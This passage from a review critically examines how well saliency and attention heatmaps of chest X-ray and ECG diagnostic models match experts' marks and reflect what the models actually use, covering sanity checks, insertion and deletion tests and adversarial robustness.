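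### Adding and removing the highlighted parts

Nguyen and colleagues tested faithfulness directly with insertion and deletion tests. The insertion test adds parts of the recording a tenth at a time, from highest to lowest map value, and measures the classification score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score rises early and its average is high. The deletion test removes the parts in the same order, so if the map is faithful, the score drops sharply early on and its average is low.

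For example, suppose a classifier gives an empty recording a score of 0 and a complete one 0.9. If it gives the brightest half of the recording alone 0.8, the three insertion scores (0, 0.8 and 0.9) average 0.57. If it gives the recording without that half 0.3, the three deletion scores (0.9, 0.3 and 0) average 0.40.

| Model | Localisation (%) | Classification (%) | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
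|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 50.1 | 59.1 | 23.3 | 21.6 | 1.7 |
| ECG-FM | 50.3 | 83.4 | 25.2 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| HeartLang | 50.3 | 77.1 | 23.5 | 20.8 | 2.7 |
| TolerantECG | 59.2 | 90.3 | 35.9 | 22.8 | 13.1 |
| METS | 59.3 | 88.1 | 38.4 | 21.2 | 17.2 |
| MERL | 61.1 | 88.8 | 35.5 | 20.1 | 15.4 |
| ECGAD | 71.6 | 75.0 | 32.6 | 22.7 | 9.9 |
| IECG, last layer supervised | 73.9 | 90.0 | 43.3 | 26.2 | 17.1 |
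| IECG, rollout supervised | 75.6 | 89.1 | 45.9 | 33.2 | 12.7 |

IECG with rollout has the best insertion score, but every other model with a deletion score does better on deletion, including Nguyen and colleagues' own version with last-layer supervision. They write only that "some baselines" do better on deletion, and they take the insertion score as confirmation that the highlighted regions are crucial to the predictions.

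A high insertion score means that the model can recover much of its answer from the highlighted parts alone. A high deletion score means that the model can still answer without them, so they are not crucial in the ordinary sense. An ECG has about ten beats in each of twelve leads, so a model can lose the highlighted parts and still find the same abnormality elsewhere. But this applies to every model in the table, and METS, MERL and TolerantECG classify about as well as IECG and lose much more when their highlighted parts are removed.

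Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score allows for the fact that a weak classifier has little performance to lose in either test. By this measure, IECG with rollout scores lower than METS, MERL, TolerantECG and ECG-FM, none of which had attention supervision. ECG-FM's map is no better than chance at finding what cardiologists marked, yet it separates the parts of the ECG that affect ECG-FM's predictions from those that don't about as well as IECG's map does for IECG. The scale is unclear because Nguyen and colleagues describe these scores as AUC-ROC values, but most are far below 50, the value expected from guessing.

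Nguyen and colleagues give no insertion or deletion scores for the version of IECG without attention supervision, which has the same design and training data. Comparing the two versions would show whether supervision tied the diagnosis to the flagged segments, because if it did, the supervised version should do better on both tests. A more specific check would be to shorten a long PR interval in the recording to a normal length and see whether the diagnosis of first-degree block disappears, then, for comparison, make an equally large change in a part the map doesn't highlight.

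The tuned X-ray generator doesn't make a diagnosis, so it still needs the controls that the unmodified generator lacked. Swapping "right" for "left" in the prompt would no longer reveal much, because the training rewards maps that follow those words. Replacing the X-ray with one from a healthy patient would be more informative.

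## Saliency maps of chest X-ray classifiers tested against radiologists

Researchers have tested saliency maps, the heatmaps of diagnostic classifiers, much more thoroughly than the cross-attention maps of diffusion models. They have compared saliency maps with radiologists' outlines and checked how the maps change after replacing the classifier's weights with random numbers, retraining the classifier or altering the X-ray. Most of the common methods for making these maps do badly on at least one of these tests.

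### From the diagnosis back to the image

A classifier produces a score for each disease. The simplest saliency map, the gradient map, shows how fast a disease's score changes as each individual pixel gets slightly brighter. If a classifier used only two pixels, a and b, and its pneumonia score was 3a + 0.5b, the gradient map would be 3 at a and 0.5 at b. In a real network, the gradient varies from image to image and describes only the effect of small changes in brightness.

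Several methods build on the gradient. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients averages the gradients over a series of images that change step by step from a blank image to the X-ray, then multiplies the average at each pixel by the difference between the X-ray and the blank image. If the blank image is black, every black pixel in the X-ray gets a value of zero, which is a drawback for pneumothorax, where the evidence is dark. XRAI uses integrated gradients to score whole regions instead of single pixels. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network.

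GradCAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on the network's last convolutional layer. This layer describes the image on a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in some networks, as a stack of feature maps that each respond to a particular pattern. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the disease score with respect to every value in every feature map.
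2. Average the gradients over each feature map, which gives one weight per map.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add them up.
4. Set negative values to zero and enlarge the result to the size of the X-ray.

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At position A their values are 2 and 1, so the heatmap value is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. At position B their values are 0 and 3, which gives −0.6, and step 4 turns this into 0. The averaging in step 2 gives each pattern the same weight everywhere, so if a pattern affected the diagnosis only at the base of the lung, GradCAM would still highlight it at the top.

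All these saliency methods start from the score for one disease and work backwards through the network. A network computes its cross-attention weights on the way forward, before it produces any output, so saliency maps are more directly linked to the output than attention maps are.

### Locating pneumothorax and pneumonia

The most complete comparison is *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), which tested eight saliency methods. The four tests covered whether the maps found the disease, whether they depended on the network's trained weights, whether retraining the same network gave similar maps (repeatability), and whether a different network gave similar maps (reproducibility). The researchers trained two networks, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, on two public datasets, one of 10,675 X-rays with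 pneumothorax marked by outlines and one of 14,863 X-rays with pneumonia marked by boxes.

They measured localisation by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the expert's mark, and recall is the share of the mark that the map highlights. AUPRC is stricter than the pixel AUC-ROC when the diseased area is small. Suppose the mark covers 1,000 of 100,000 pixels, and a map highlights 900 of them along with 9,900 healthy pixels. The AUC-ROC uses the hit rate (90%) and the false-alarm rate (10%), which both look good, but the precision is only 900/10,800, or about 8%.

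Arun and colleagues compared each method with two baselines. The low baseline was a single fixed map, the average of the marks on other patients' X-rays. The high baseline was a network trained on the marks, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia.

| AUPRC on the test images | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (integrated gradients with smoothing) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
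| Fixed average map | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on the marks | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI beat the fixed map, which is the same for every patient. On pneumonia, the other seven methods, including GradCAM, scored lower than the fixed map. On pneumothorax, GradCAM and two guided methods did not differ significantly from it, and the other four were worse. The studies of diffusion models on real X-rays lack this control, and the pneumonia result shows how high a map can score using only the usual position of a disease.

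### Replacing the weights with random numbers

The second test, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), randomises a trained network's layers one after another, starting from the output, and compares the saliency map with the original after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should look very different from the trained network's. If the two maps look alike, the method is showing something about the image or the network's design, and it can't explain what the network learned.

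In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. They argued that if a map did not change after someone randomly assigned diagnoses to CT scans, it would not explain anything about the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed these tests, while guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Pixels switched between counting for and against the answer almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the bird in the test image was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which involves no training, and its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. A map that traces the outline of a lung can therefore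 look convincing without containing any information about the classifier.

Arun and colleagues applied the weight test to chest X-rays, measuring similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. To pass, a method's map after randomisation had to be less similar to the original than its maps of different X-rays were to each other on average. For example, if a method's maps of two random patients have an average SSIM of 0.6, and randomising the network leaves a map with an SSIM of 0.7 to the original, the method fails, because erasing everything the network learned changed the map less than switching to another patient would.

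On both datasets, GradCAM, guided backpropagation and the combination of the two passed the test for sensitivity to what the network had learned, while XRAI, the best method at locating disease, failed it. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients located the disease better with a random network than with the trained one, and two other methods showed no significant difference.

Guided backpropagation passed here but failed in the original tests. This may be partly because chest X-rays all have the same layout, so a method's maps of two patients may already look much alike, which would give it a high, easily met threshold. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises the broader objection that the outcome depends on the task. It describes networks trained to recognise one of two objects in an image, so the researchers knew which object a good map should highlight.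 Guided backpropagation passed this modified check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) tabulates the published results, lists GradCAM's as partial or dependent on the variant, and cautions that the results depend on the implementation, network and dataset.

The test is therefore more useful for identifying bad maps than for confirming that a map is good. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends checking any finding about a network by running the same analysis on a randomised one, but calls correcting the false findings this reveals "a low bar".

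### Training the network again

Arun and colleagues tested repeatability by training InceptionV3 twice and comparing the two models' maps of the same X-rays. They tested reproducibility by comparing InceptionV3's maps with DenseNet121's. They used two thresholds for similarity, an SSIM of 0.5 and a higher one set by the similarity between two networks trained on the experts' marks.

| Method | Beats the fixed average map | Changes when weights are random | Repeatability above 0.5 | Reproducibility above 0.5 |
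|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided GradCAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, smoothed integrated gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

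XRAI was the most repeatable method, with an SSIM of 0.64 on pneumothorax and 0.84 on pneumonia, compared with 0.18 and 0.27 for SmoothGrad. But a map that does not depend on the model's weights will stay the same when the weights change, so XRAI's repeatability may come from the same defect that made it fail the randomisation test.

Low repeatability is also hard to interpret, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, and faithful maps would then differ. Arun and colleagues accept that the explanations don't have to agree, but consider some stability desirable. The higher benchmark was also hard to meet, since two U-Nets agreed on pneumothorax with an SSIM of 0.98, probably in part because their outlines leave most of the image blank. Low repeatability is still a practical problem for clinicians, because routine retraining of the software could move the highlighted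 area on the same X-ray without changing the diagnosis.

### How well radiologists agree with each other

A saliency map's score depends on the marks used to judge it, so a fair test also needs to measure how well a second expert matches those marks. CheXlocalize, a benchmark published in 2022, includes this comparison. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection from Stanford. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point of each. The test set has 668 X-rays from 500 patients.

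GradCAM on a DenseNet121 was generally the best of the seven saliency methods tested, but on average its mIoU was 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate (top-1 accuracy) was 29% lower.

The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76% for mIoU and 66% for hit rate. The maps also did badly on support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The classifier detected these with an AUC-ROC of 0.97, but the brightest point of its map landed on one in only 36% of cases, against 93% for radiologists. Across all findings, the maps did worse on small, elongated or irregular shapes. GradCAM's resolution explains some of this. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each square of its 14 by 14 grid is about 143 pixels wide, far thicker than a tube.

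GradCAM had a higher mIoU than the radiologists on atelectasis and consolidation, and more than double theirs on consolidation. However, the point radiologists chose for a consolidation fell inside their colleagues' outline only 51% of the time. When experts disagree this much about where a finding is, a low or high overlap score is weak evidence of how good the map is. Even on enlarged hearts, where the radiologists agreed best, their mIoU was only 0.72.

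The CheXlocalize researchers note that a poor overlap score can't show whether the classifier or the saliency method is at fault. They consider a misleading method the worse case, because it could lead people to reject a good classifier. They found that maps overlapped better when the classifier was more confident, but the correlation was weak (0.29).

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Saliency maps from newer classifiers and newer methods still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested GradCAM on classifiers from one American hospital, using X-rays from that hospital and others. On 520 findings that radiologists had also marked, the map's brightest point fell inside the finding's outline in 57.5% of cases for a DenseNet121 and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.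 The DenseNet121's rate was 32.7% on Vietnamese X-rays and 48.7% at its own hospital, though the two collections also differ in other ways. Rates varied widely by finding, reaching 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the classifier's own hospital.

Methods designed for transformers do not clearly outperform other methods either. *AtomEx* (2026) compares several on CheXlocalize. For pleural effusion, GradCAM, two transformer methods and the paper's own method had similar IoUs, between 0.21 and 0.25. That is 2.5 to 3 times the score of a box placed in the centre of the image, so the maps contain information about location. For oedema, AtomEx scored 0.251 and the centred box 0.235, a difference that could be chance, although the other three methods did better. Larger networks do not consistently help, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*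 (2026).

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) changes the classifier so that it needs no saliency method. The network cuts the X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately and averages the scores. The heatmap displays the individual scores. Nothing passes between squares before the averaging, so the map shows exactly how much each square contributed. Across the ten CheXlocalize findings, the network's AUC-ROC was 0.907, against 0.908 for an ordinary network of the same type. Its hit rate was 0.485, against 0.376 for GradCAM on the ordinary network and 0.814 for radiologists.

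MedicalPatchNet's map still points outside the radiologists' outline about half the time, because the network used evidence that radiologists did not mark. When it wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, its map followed the chest tube. GradCAM and two related methods highlighted the tube too, so saliency maps can expose such shortcuts. Wienholt and colleagues add that ranking explanations by their overlap with radiologists' outlines can favour the wrong method. If a network detected fractures only from an "R" printed on the film, highlighting random bones would score better than highlighting the letter. MedicalPatchNet can't combine evidence from distant parts of the chest, and its map doesn't show which detail inside a square mattered.

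Tests of faithfulness can themselves be unreliable. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran deletion tests, in which lower scores are better, on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When they painted image patches black, the best method scored 0.346 and deleting patches in random order scored 0.355, so the maps seemed useless. When they instead made the transformer ignore the patches, GradCAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512.

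In the second version, the class token's attention in the last layer scored 0.407, clearly better than chance at finding what the network used but worse than GradCAM. Much of GradCAM's advantage came from its maps being specific to one diagnosis. Averaging them over all three possible diagnoses worsened its score to 0.475. HiResCAM, a variant that does not average gradients and aims to be more faithful, scored 0.417. The classifier was only 57% accurate, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate ones.

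### Altered X-rays

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2023), Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested whether saliency maps change when a classifier's prediction does. Using two classifiers trained on CheXpert and seven saliency methods, they searched for tiny pixel changes that would reverse the prediction but leave the map unchanged. In one X-ray, the predicted probability of atelectasis fell from 67% to 2% while the maps stayed similar. Over the test set, the classifiers' AUC-ROC dropped from 0.88 to 0.05 or less, but the maps' average structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals was at least 0.76.

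In the reverse test, they altered images to shift the heatmap towards a square in the top right corner while keeping the prediction the same. The AUC-ROC remained at 0.88 for every method, although the maps had moved far from the originals.

Zhang and colleagues summarised both experiments with a consistency score, the prediction–saliency correlation (PSC). For each altered X-ray, they measured how much the prediction and the map changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The PSC is the correlation between the two sets of changes. Suppose the predictions for three X-rays change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. If the maps change by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, the PSC is 1, because each map changes half as much as its prediction. If the maps instead change by 0.10, 0.30 and 0.05, the PSC is −0.5. The researchers count anything above 0.5 as a high correlation.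 The best score was 0.26 when they attacked the prediction and 0.13 when they attacked the map.

The PSC is a correlation, so it ignores the scale of map changes. Changes of 0.0005, 0.0010 and 0.0030 would also score 1, although no reader could see them. The experiments test a worst case, because an algorithm searched for images in which the map and the prediction would not change together. Ordinary X-rays do not contain such deliberate changes. The results show that a familiar-looking map can accompany a wrong diagnosis, but they do not measure how often this happens in a hospital.

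The test of a commercial research prototype is closer to practice, because the researchers had no access to its design. They altered the X-rays to fool three networks of their own and then ran them through the prototype. Its average AUC-ROC over four findings fell by 8.6%, while its maps barely changed (SSIM above 0.88). This is weaker evidence than the attacks on their own networks, because with a drop of this size, many of the prototype's predictions may have changed little, in which case their maps would not be expected to change either.

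Two radiologists then each tried to pick the altered image in 270 pairs of original and altered images. The radiologist with 15 years of experience was right in 121 pairs (44.8%) and the one with two years in 63 (23.3%). Guessing would give about 135 correct answers. The first result fits the conclusion that experts can't recognise the alterations. The second is too low for guessing, so that reader either saw a difference but usually mistook the altered image for the original, or was allowed to leave pairs unanswered.

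### The same tests on cross-attention maps

Studies of diffusion models for chest X-rays and ECGs have focused on localisation, the first of these tests. The table gives the results reported in the main studies, by Dombrowski, Vilouras, Nützel, Lai and their colleagues.

| Test | Cross-attention maps of medical diffusion models |
|---|---|
| Overlap with experts' marks | Reported for X-rays; not for ECGTwin |
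| Comparison with a second group of experts | Not reported |
| Comparison with a fixed average map | Not reported |
| Random weights | Not reported; one study scored a model before its X-ray training |
| Shuffled training labels | Not reported |
| Repeatability | In part: three trainings, with scores but no comparison of the maps |
| Reproducibility | In part: different text encoders, again compared only by score |
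| Small changes to the X-ray | Not reported |

The partial results are not reassuring. In Dombrowski and colleagues' study, Stable Diffusion's maps for pneumothorax were nearly as good before any training on X-rays as after training with the text encoder frozen. This comparison is only roughly equivalent to the randomisation test, because the network had already been trained on photographs and so its weights weren't random. When the text encoder was trained too, the pneumothorax maps varied widely from one training run to the next.

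All the missing tests are feasible. For the randomisation test, a researcher would replace the U-Net's weights with random values layer by layer, rerun it on the same noisy X-ray and phrase, and compare each map with the original. The threshold for passing could be the similarity between maps of different patients, as in Arun and colleagues' study. The comparison should use the raw attention weights as well as the coloured map, because rescaling can make a nearly uniform map look sharp.

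For the data test, the researcher would shuffle the reports among the X-rays and retrain the generator. The generator could still learn to draw realistic chests, but not which words go with which abnormality. If the map for "effusion" still fell on the base of the lung, it would reflect anatomy or knowledge from earlier training on photographs.

The PSC needs an output to compare with the map, but a generator running on a real X-ray makes no diagnosis. The difference between its noise estimates with and without the phrase could be used instead. The researcher would alter each X-ray slightly, measure how much this difference and the attention map change, and correlate the two changes. Small random alterations would show how the maps behave under ordinary variation between X-ray machines, and a search like Zhang and colleagues' would show the worst case.

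## ECG heatmaps compared with cardiologists' marks

Researchers have tested the heatmaps of diagnostic ECG models less often than those of X-ray classifiers. The review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a survey of 45 studies that found explainable AI for ECGs insufficiently validated for clinical use. ECGs are also harder to explain with heatmaps than X-rays, because much of the evidence is spread across the recording.

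### Where, but not what

Bazi, Aljuhani and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Hybrid CNN-State-Space-Attention Backbone* that some signs on an ECG are local, such as the shape of a QRS complex, while others depend on longer stretches of time and on consistency across leads. Doctors judge a rhythm by the spacing of beats over several seconds and a conduction delay by the length of an interval. They find the heart's electrical axis, the overall direction in which the impulse travels, by comparing leads.

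Left anterior fascicular block, a delay in one of the branches that carry the impulse to the left ventricle, combines several of these signs. In *SIM-ECG*, KC, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier with doctors' marks on some of its ECGs and showed their medical team its heatmaps alongside those of a version trained without marks. The doctors didn't know which was which and always preferred the maps from the version trained with marks. In a recording with this block, one doctor praised the preferred map for highlighting the shifted axis, the long QRS complex and the unusual shapes and voltages in particular leads. But the map only coloured the twelve leads from blue to red, so the doctor had to read the axis, duration and voltage from the ECG underneath. A network that had relied on only one of these features could have produced the same colours.

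The main objection to ECG heatmaps from a group in Utrecht is that they show that "something important" lies in a region without identifying it. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument. Van de Leur, one of its authors, had already argued for a different approach with Hassink and Van Es in *Variational auto-encoders improve explainability over currently employed heatmap methods* (2022). A highlighted T wave could refer to the wave's height, its shape or the QT interval, which ends with it. Suppose two patients have identical T waves but QT intervals of 0.36 and 0.48 seconds. If a network detects the longer interval and its map highlights the second patient's T wave, a reader may look for something wrong with the wave itself and find nothing.

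Heatmaps also show each part of the signal separately, although diagnoses often depend on combinations. Arends and colleagues give the example of a raised ST segment in leads V2 and V3, which need not be a sign of disease but becomes one when other leads show opposite changes. They rank explanations on six levels, from 0 (a bare prediction) to 5 (reasoning like an expert's), and place heatmaps at level 1. Level 2 explanations show how changing the ECG would change the prediction, and level 3 explanations name the feature.

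A missing wave is even harder to highlight. If the reference signal is a flat line at zero, integrated gradients and similar methods give any flat stretch of the ECG a value near zero, a weakness they also have with the black pixels of an X-ray. In atrial fibrillation, the ECG is often nearly flat where the P wave should be, so the map would be faint there even if the network relied on the wave's absence.

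### What a more specific explanation costs

The Utrecht group's alternative is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a heartbeat into a few features and rebuilds the beat from them. Raising or lowering one feature changes the rebuilt beat smoothly, for example by flattening the T wave, so a reader can see what the feature represents. *Quest for the ideal assessment of electrical ventricular dyssynchrony* describes the group's version, FactorECG, which learned 21 such features from 1.1 million ECGs.

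In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary networks with models built on autoencoder features to measure how much accuracy this approach loses. They describe explanations added after training, which include heatmaps, as "ambiguous, unreliable, and inconsistent". Later work cites them as having demonstrated this, but they were summarising other people's research.

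| Model and input | Error in estimating age (years) | Predicting sex (AUC-ROC) | Predicting death within five years (AUC-ROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, ten-second ECG | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary network, one typical beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary network, beat rebuilt by the autoencoder | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Linear model, 80 autoencoder features | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

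Only the linear model in this table lets a reader trace a prediction to particular features, and it is clearly the least accurate. Some of the difference in accuracy may not matter clinically, because Patlatzoglou and colleagues suspect that ordinary networks also use traces of muscle activity and pacemakers. A heatmap leaves the trained network unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but it also isn't guaranteed to match what the network does.

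### Twelve methods on ninety networks

ECG heatmaps often look sensible. In *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022) applied saliency methods to a trained network and reported that the network had learned features similar to diagnostic criteria. The reliability of such a conclusion depends on the method that produced the maps. Arends and colleagues tested 12 of these methods.

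The study used 873,710 ECGs, each reduced to one typical beat. For each of nine diagnoses, it trained ten networks from different random starting points, and their average AUC-ROC exceeded 0.95 for every diagnosis. The ten networks therefore performed about equally well, but their maps of the same ECG often differed. For most methods, the average correlation between the maps was between 0.41 and 0.65. It was 0.82 for SmoothGrad and only 0.29 for guided backpropagation combined with GradCAM.

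The next test randomised the layers of one network that detects atrial fibrillation. Most methods' maps then lost all resemblance to the originals, as they should. Maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation still somewhat resembled the originals after the network had lost everything it had learned.

In the last test, Arends and colleagues replaced the most highlighted 1% of the ECG signal with values interpolated from its neighbours, plus random noise, and repeated this until they had replaced 30%. If a map highlights what the network uses, the AUC-ROC should fall quickly. It fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad and to about 0.75 for most methods. With GradCAM it was still 0.92, so the network hardly needed the parts that GradCAM highlighted. GradCAM had been among the better methods on chest X-rays, but those results didn't carry over to ECGs.

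The study used a single typical beat, which leaves out most of the information about the spacing of beats. Two of the nine diagnoses, sinus bradycardia (a slow heart rate) and sinus tachycardia (a fast one), depend on that spacing. The networks must have recognised these largely from other signs, so the maps can't show how a network would use the rhythm.

### Twenty patches and two cardiologists

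*Masked Training for Robust Arrhythmia Detection from Digitalized Multiple Layout ECG Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's attention directly with cardiologists' choices. The model, PatchECG, works on ECGs recovered from paper printouts and photographs. It cuts each lead into patches of 64 readings and passes them through a transformer. On 400 recordings from a Beijing hospital, half of them from patients with atrial fibrillation, it detected the condition with an AUC-ROC of 0.778.

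For 20 of these recordings, ten with atrial fibrillation and ten without, two cardiologists each chose the 20 patches they considered most relevant to the diagnosis. The 20 patches the model attended to most matched 20.5% of Doctor A's choices, about four of the 20, and 36.0% of Doctor B's, about seven. The doctors matched each other on 41.8%, or about eight.

Some overlap would occur by chance. If a doctor has chosen 20 of N patches, each patch the model picks at random has a 20/N chance of being one of them. Zhang and colleagues give neither N nor the number of readings per second, but only a few values are possible. PTB-XL, the dataset they trained on, comes in versions with 100 and 500 readings per second. N also depends on the layout of the printout, which determines how many seconds of each lead are visible. The table counts only complete patches and leaves out any extra rhythm strip.

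| Layout (rows × columns) | Seconds per lead | Patches, 100 readings per second | Chance overlap | Patches, 500 readings per second | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 1 | 10 | 180 | 11% | 936 | 2% |
| 6 × 2 | 5 | 84 | 24% | 468 | 4% |
| 3 × 4 | 2.5 | 36 | 56% | 228 | 9% |

Most of the hospital's recordings had the first layout, so chance agreement was probably about 11% or 2%, and the model's agreement with both doctors was higher. But if the lower sampling rate applies and many of the 20 recordings had one of the other layouts, the agreement with Doctor A could be no better than chance.

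Assuming the first layout, the model's agreement with Doctor B is 81% to 85% of the way from chance to the agreement between the two doctors. For Doctor A, it is 31% to 46% of the way. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attention captures segments "broadly consistent with clinical expert judgment", and they write in their abstract that its agreement with clinicians approaches the agreement between clinicians. The results support this for Doctor B but not for Doctor A. It would be fairer to say that the model's choices are related to the cardiologists' choices, and that the cardiologists agreed on fewer than half of theirs.

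A model can agree with each doctor more than the doctors agree with each other, so their 41.8% agreement is useful for comparison but is not the upper limit the researchers take it to be. For example, if Doctor A chooses patches 1 to 4 and Doctor B chooses patches 3 to 6, they share half their choices. A model that chooses patches 2 to 5 shares three of its four with each doctor.

Comparing the model with a simple rule would be a harder test than comparing it with chance. Cardiologists usually look for P waves in leads II and V1, where they tend to be clearest, so a rule that always picked patches from those leads might match the doctors' choices as well as the model did. Such a rule would be the equivalent of the fixed average map that beat most saliency methods on chest X-rays. The study doesn't include this comparison or report the overlap separately for correct and incorrect diagnoses.

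Even perfect overlap between the heatmap and the cardiologists' marks wouldn't show that PatchECG used the marked patches. Before the transformer, one part of the network rearranges groups of patches in an order it learns and adds the rearranged sequence to the original. If the learned order differs from the original, the vector at a lead II patch's position also contains information from another patch, perhaps from V4. The transformer then mixes information from the patches further.

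Zhang and colleagues show recordings that the model misdiagnosed. In one, poor digitisation filled the signal with noise, and the model attended to patches without the typical signs of atrial fibrillation and missed the diagnosis. In another, the tall waves of one lead overlapped the lead above it on the paper, and the model wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. The researchers think it mistook the resulting jitter for the small, rapid waves of that condition. In such cases a map could alert a doctor, who would see that the highlighted stretch is an artefact. But these are single selected examples, and the researchers inferred the explanation about jitter from where the attention fell.

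### The same map for right and wrong answers

Cardiologists can't mark the correct region for some conditions that AI now detects on ECGs. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (2026) considers interpretability especially important for these conditions, which doctors don't traditionally diagnose from an ECG. One is a low ejection fraction, which means the left ventricle pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Doctors normally measure this with a heart ultrasound.

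Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, trained a transformer to detect ejection fractions of 40% or less. On 4,092 patients from three sites not used in training, it had an AUC-ROC of 0.88. It detected 290 of the 357 patients with the condition but also raised 708 false alarms, so 71% of the patients it flagged did not have the condition. That can be acceptable for a test used to decide who gets a scan.

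The researchers averaged the last layer's attention weights across heads, three copies of the model and all the patients in each outcome group.

| Outcome | Patients | Attention on the QRS complex | Attention on the ST segment and T wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition correctly detected | 290 | Strong | Weaker, but present |
| False alarm | 708 | Strong | Similar to correct detections |
| Condition missed | 67 | Strong | Little |
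| Condition correctly ruled out | 3,027 | Strong | Little |

The maps differ slightly between positive and negative predictions but hardly at all between right and wrong ones. A faithful map might well behave like this, because the same evidence can lead to a right or a wrong prediction, but a map that does can't help a doctor catch errors. A doctor who accepted every positive prediction with attention on the QRS complex, a sensible place to look for ventricular disease, would probably accept most of the 708 false positives.

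The false alarms were also understandable, because these patients often had heart disease that changes the ECG without lowering the ejection fraction to 40%. Of these patients, 55% had a diagnosis of heart failure, compared with 25% of those correctly ruled out, and 18% had a conduction abnormality, compared with 6%. The average QRS complex was broad in both false alarms and correct detections, but tall and narrow in missed cases. The groups therefore differed in the shape of the complex, while the map showed only its location. A heatmap can reveal when a model focuses on the wrong part of the ECG, such as an artefact, but not when it focuses on the right part and still gives the wrong prediction.

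These maps call for caution because similar averages can conceal differences between individual patients. Ozek and colleagues say that the maps are population summaries and unsuitable for interpreting a single patient's ECG. The software also cuts the recording into inputs that run from the peak of one QRS complex, past the next, to the peak of a third. The complexes therefore sit at the edges and near the middle, and a model that favoured those positions would produce much the same map whatever the waves looked like. The researchers don't report randomising the weights or removing the highlighted parts. Like ECGTwin's map, theirs has one weight per moment for all twelve leads, so it can't show which lead mattered.

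### Colouring a path through the heart

CineECG uses the twelve leads to reconstruct the average path of the electrical impulse through a three-dimensional model of the heart. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show doctors a heatmap as one coloured path instead of twelve coloured leads.

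They trained a network on 8,000 twelve-lead ECGs to separate normal from abnormal recordings, and it was 83% accurate. A second network, trained on the CineECG paths, was 79% accurate. They then computed saliency maps for the first network, summed the values across all twelve leads at each moment, and used the totals to colour the CineECG path.

Two experts marked the important segments in 20 more recordings, half of them normal, without seeing the original diagnosis or the model's prediction. The researchers measured the overlap between the map and the experts' marks with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If the map and the marks each cover 100 milliseconds and share 50, the Dice score is 100/200, or 0.50.

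| Map | Dice score (95% interval) | Rank correlation with the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve-lead network, shown on the leads | 0.47 (0.44–0.52) | 0.18 |
| Twelve-lead network, projected onto the path | 0.56 (0.51–0.62) | 0.22 |
| CineECG network, shown on the path | 0.49 (0.43–0.56) | 0.03 |

The projected map has the best score, but the comparison favours it in several ways. The two maps had different targets because the experts marked the leads and the path separately. On the path, a map only has to find the right moment, while on the leads it also has to give the right values in each lead. The researchers chose the saliency method, the processing of its values and the threshold that gave the highest Dice score on the same 20 recordings. They had 12 combinations of method and processing to choose from for the leads and 24 for the path, because the path could display maps from either network.

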